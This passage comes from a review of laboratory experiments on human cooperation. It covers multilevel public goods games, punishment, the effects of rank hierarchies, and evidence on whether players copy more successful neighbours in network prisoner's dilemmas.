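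This is a correlation, and people who already care about distant strangers may seek out more international contact. Wider loyalty also does not necessarily replace local loyalty. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) found in the same six countries that people who identified with humanity also supported local and national goals (*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*). However, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that 18,411 participants cooperated more with people from their own nation, to a similar degree in all the countries studied.

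*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025) tested what happens when a local good becomes available. Each of the 171 groups had six members, divided into two local groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, everyone received one coin to keep or invest. If at least four people invested in the global good, all six received 2 coins. If at least two members of a local group invested in its good, all three members received 2 coins. In a third version, the global reward was 2.5 coins.

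| | Global good only | Local goods added | Local goods and a higher global reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested globally | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Invested in own local group | – | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Kept the coin | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average earnings over the game | 34.6 coins | 32.4 coins | 41.6 coins |

Adding local goods reduced global investment by 23 percentage points, while the share of coins that people kept hardly changed, so people moved their cooperation from the global level to the local one. They lost little by this, because four coins could produce 12 whether they went through the global good or through both local goods. In many real problems, such as climate change, local spending cannot replace global spending so easily.

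*The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (Kitakaji and Inaba, 2026) describes an experiment in which giving globally benefited the whole group more than giving locally but returned less to the giver. A point given locally returned 2/3 of a point to each of three people, including the giver, for a total of 2, while a point given globally returned half a point to each of six, for a total of 3. The 120 participants played 20 rounds, half of them with the option to punish. Spending one point on punishment took three points from the target.

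Without punishment, people kept 52.6% of their points and gave 26.4% locally and 21.0% globally. With punishment, they kept 25.2% and gave 31.0% locally and 43.8% globally. But once Kitakaji and Inaba subtracted the costs of punishment, earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

Some groups with punishment moved towards the global good and others towards the local one, a choice that the punishers in Wang and colleagues' model do not face. Disagreement over what to enforce can make punishment useless. In an earlier experiment by Otten and colleagues, punishment raised cooperation only among people who had first played an ordinary public goods game.

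Hauser et al. (2016) had groups averaging 39 people play a public goods game. After each round, each person played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. They found that reciprocity between neighbours could maintain cooperation in the large group.

### Rank

The experiments on rank cannot show whether four layers are better than two or six, because rank is different from a layer in the stacked lattices. A person's rank determines what they can earn, and people of different ranks play each other directly, while a player's layer determines whom it is linked to.

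In *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation*, Cronin, Acheson and colleagues (2015) recruited 240 people, 180 of whom played a game that required cooperation. Each person played once with every other member of a group of ten. Both partners received 20 units and chose how many to put into a pot. If the pot reached 20, it grew to 40, but otherwise they lost what they had put in. The higher-ranked partner then proposed how to divide the 40 units. If the other refused, a lottery gave all 40 to one of them, with better odds for the higher-ranked partner.

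Some groups earned their ranks through computer tasks, some received them at random, and some had none. Pairs reached the target more often without ranks. The 95% confidence interval for this effect in the statistical model was 0.14 to 0.45. Earned ranks reduced success as much as random ranks did.

The main cause was that lower-ranked people contributed less. Higher-ranked partners contributed more as the game went on, but often not enough to make up the difference. Lower-ranked people gave more when the gap in rank was small and their odds in the lottery were better, so their reluctance looks like a sensible response to the risk of getting little back.

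Antonioni, Pereda and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games*, removed the power to divide the reward. Most of their 264 participants first played 15 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Some then received ranks based on their individual earnings, and others on their group's earnings. The remaining participants skipped this game and received random ranks. All participants then played prisoner's dilemmas in which rank multiplied a person's own payoffs by 5, 4, 3 or 2.

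Cooperation was significantly lower when people had earned their ranks individually (p < 0.001), but did not differ significantly between ranks earned by groups and random ranks (p = 0.618). Antonioni and colleagues suggest that people treated rank as a reputation. The best individual earners had often profited from others' contributions, whereas members of the best groups had usually contributed a lot. Participants accordingly tended to cooperate more with low-ranked partners when ranks were earned individually, and with high-ranked partners when ranks were earned by groups.

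Another possibility is that the competition itself made people less cooperative. Those competing for individual ranks had already contributed less in the public goods game, and may have continued to cooperate less. The group with random ranks is also an imperfect baseline, because its participants came from a different pool of volunteers and had not played the first game.

Random ranks reduced cooperation in the first experiment but not in the second, probably because higher-ranked people in the first could take most of the shared reward, while those in the second had no power over their partners' earnings. Neither experiment closely matches Liang and colleagues' simulations, where rank helped cooperation by making high-ranked players more likely to be copied.

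### Do people copy the more successful?

Most models of hubs and communities assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no sign of this behaviour in their experiment with students. The students could see payoff differences on the screen, but these did not predict their next choice. That choice depended on their own last choice and on how many neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected responded little to their neighbours, or became slightly less likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated.

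Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call people who behave this way moody conditional cooperators. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already simulated a mixture of these players with steady cooperators and defectors. Cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a freely mixing population, and the large experiment then found the same result.

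Two other explanations of this kind of behaviour do not need players to copy the highest earner. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) accounts for the decline in the large experiment with a mixture of self-interest and a tendency to do what others do. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) proposes that the behaviour comes from learning.

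If people respond to what their neighbours do and ignore what those neighbours earn, a hub's high income gives it no special influence. Successful communities would also lack the advantage in spreading their strategy that the multilevel model requires. Models in which players remember past behaviour, such as O'Riordan and Sorensen's, are closer to what people did in these experiments.

The evidence against copying is not conclusive. Suri and Watts did not show players what their neighbours earned, so their experiment could hardly reveal copying. Rand and colleagues did show earnings, and their results fit a condition derived from models of copying. But a simpler rule, cooperating as long as one does not lose by it, could produce the same pattern. Cooperating with k neighbours costs k times c, so when B/c exceeds k, a single cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost, and people following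 this rule would continue to cooperate.

That rule cannot explain the large experiment either, because nobody there could lose by cooperating. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earned zero, the same as a defector would have, yet cooperation still declined. No rule proposed so far clearly accounts for both results.

Most of these games also lasted only 10 to 60 rounds, while simulations often run for thousands. People might copy successful neighbours, firms or villages over years even if they do not do so within an hour. The experiments had no stacked layers or deeply nested modules, and their hubs were small. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to people and note that network structure may still matter for microbes.
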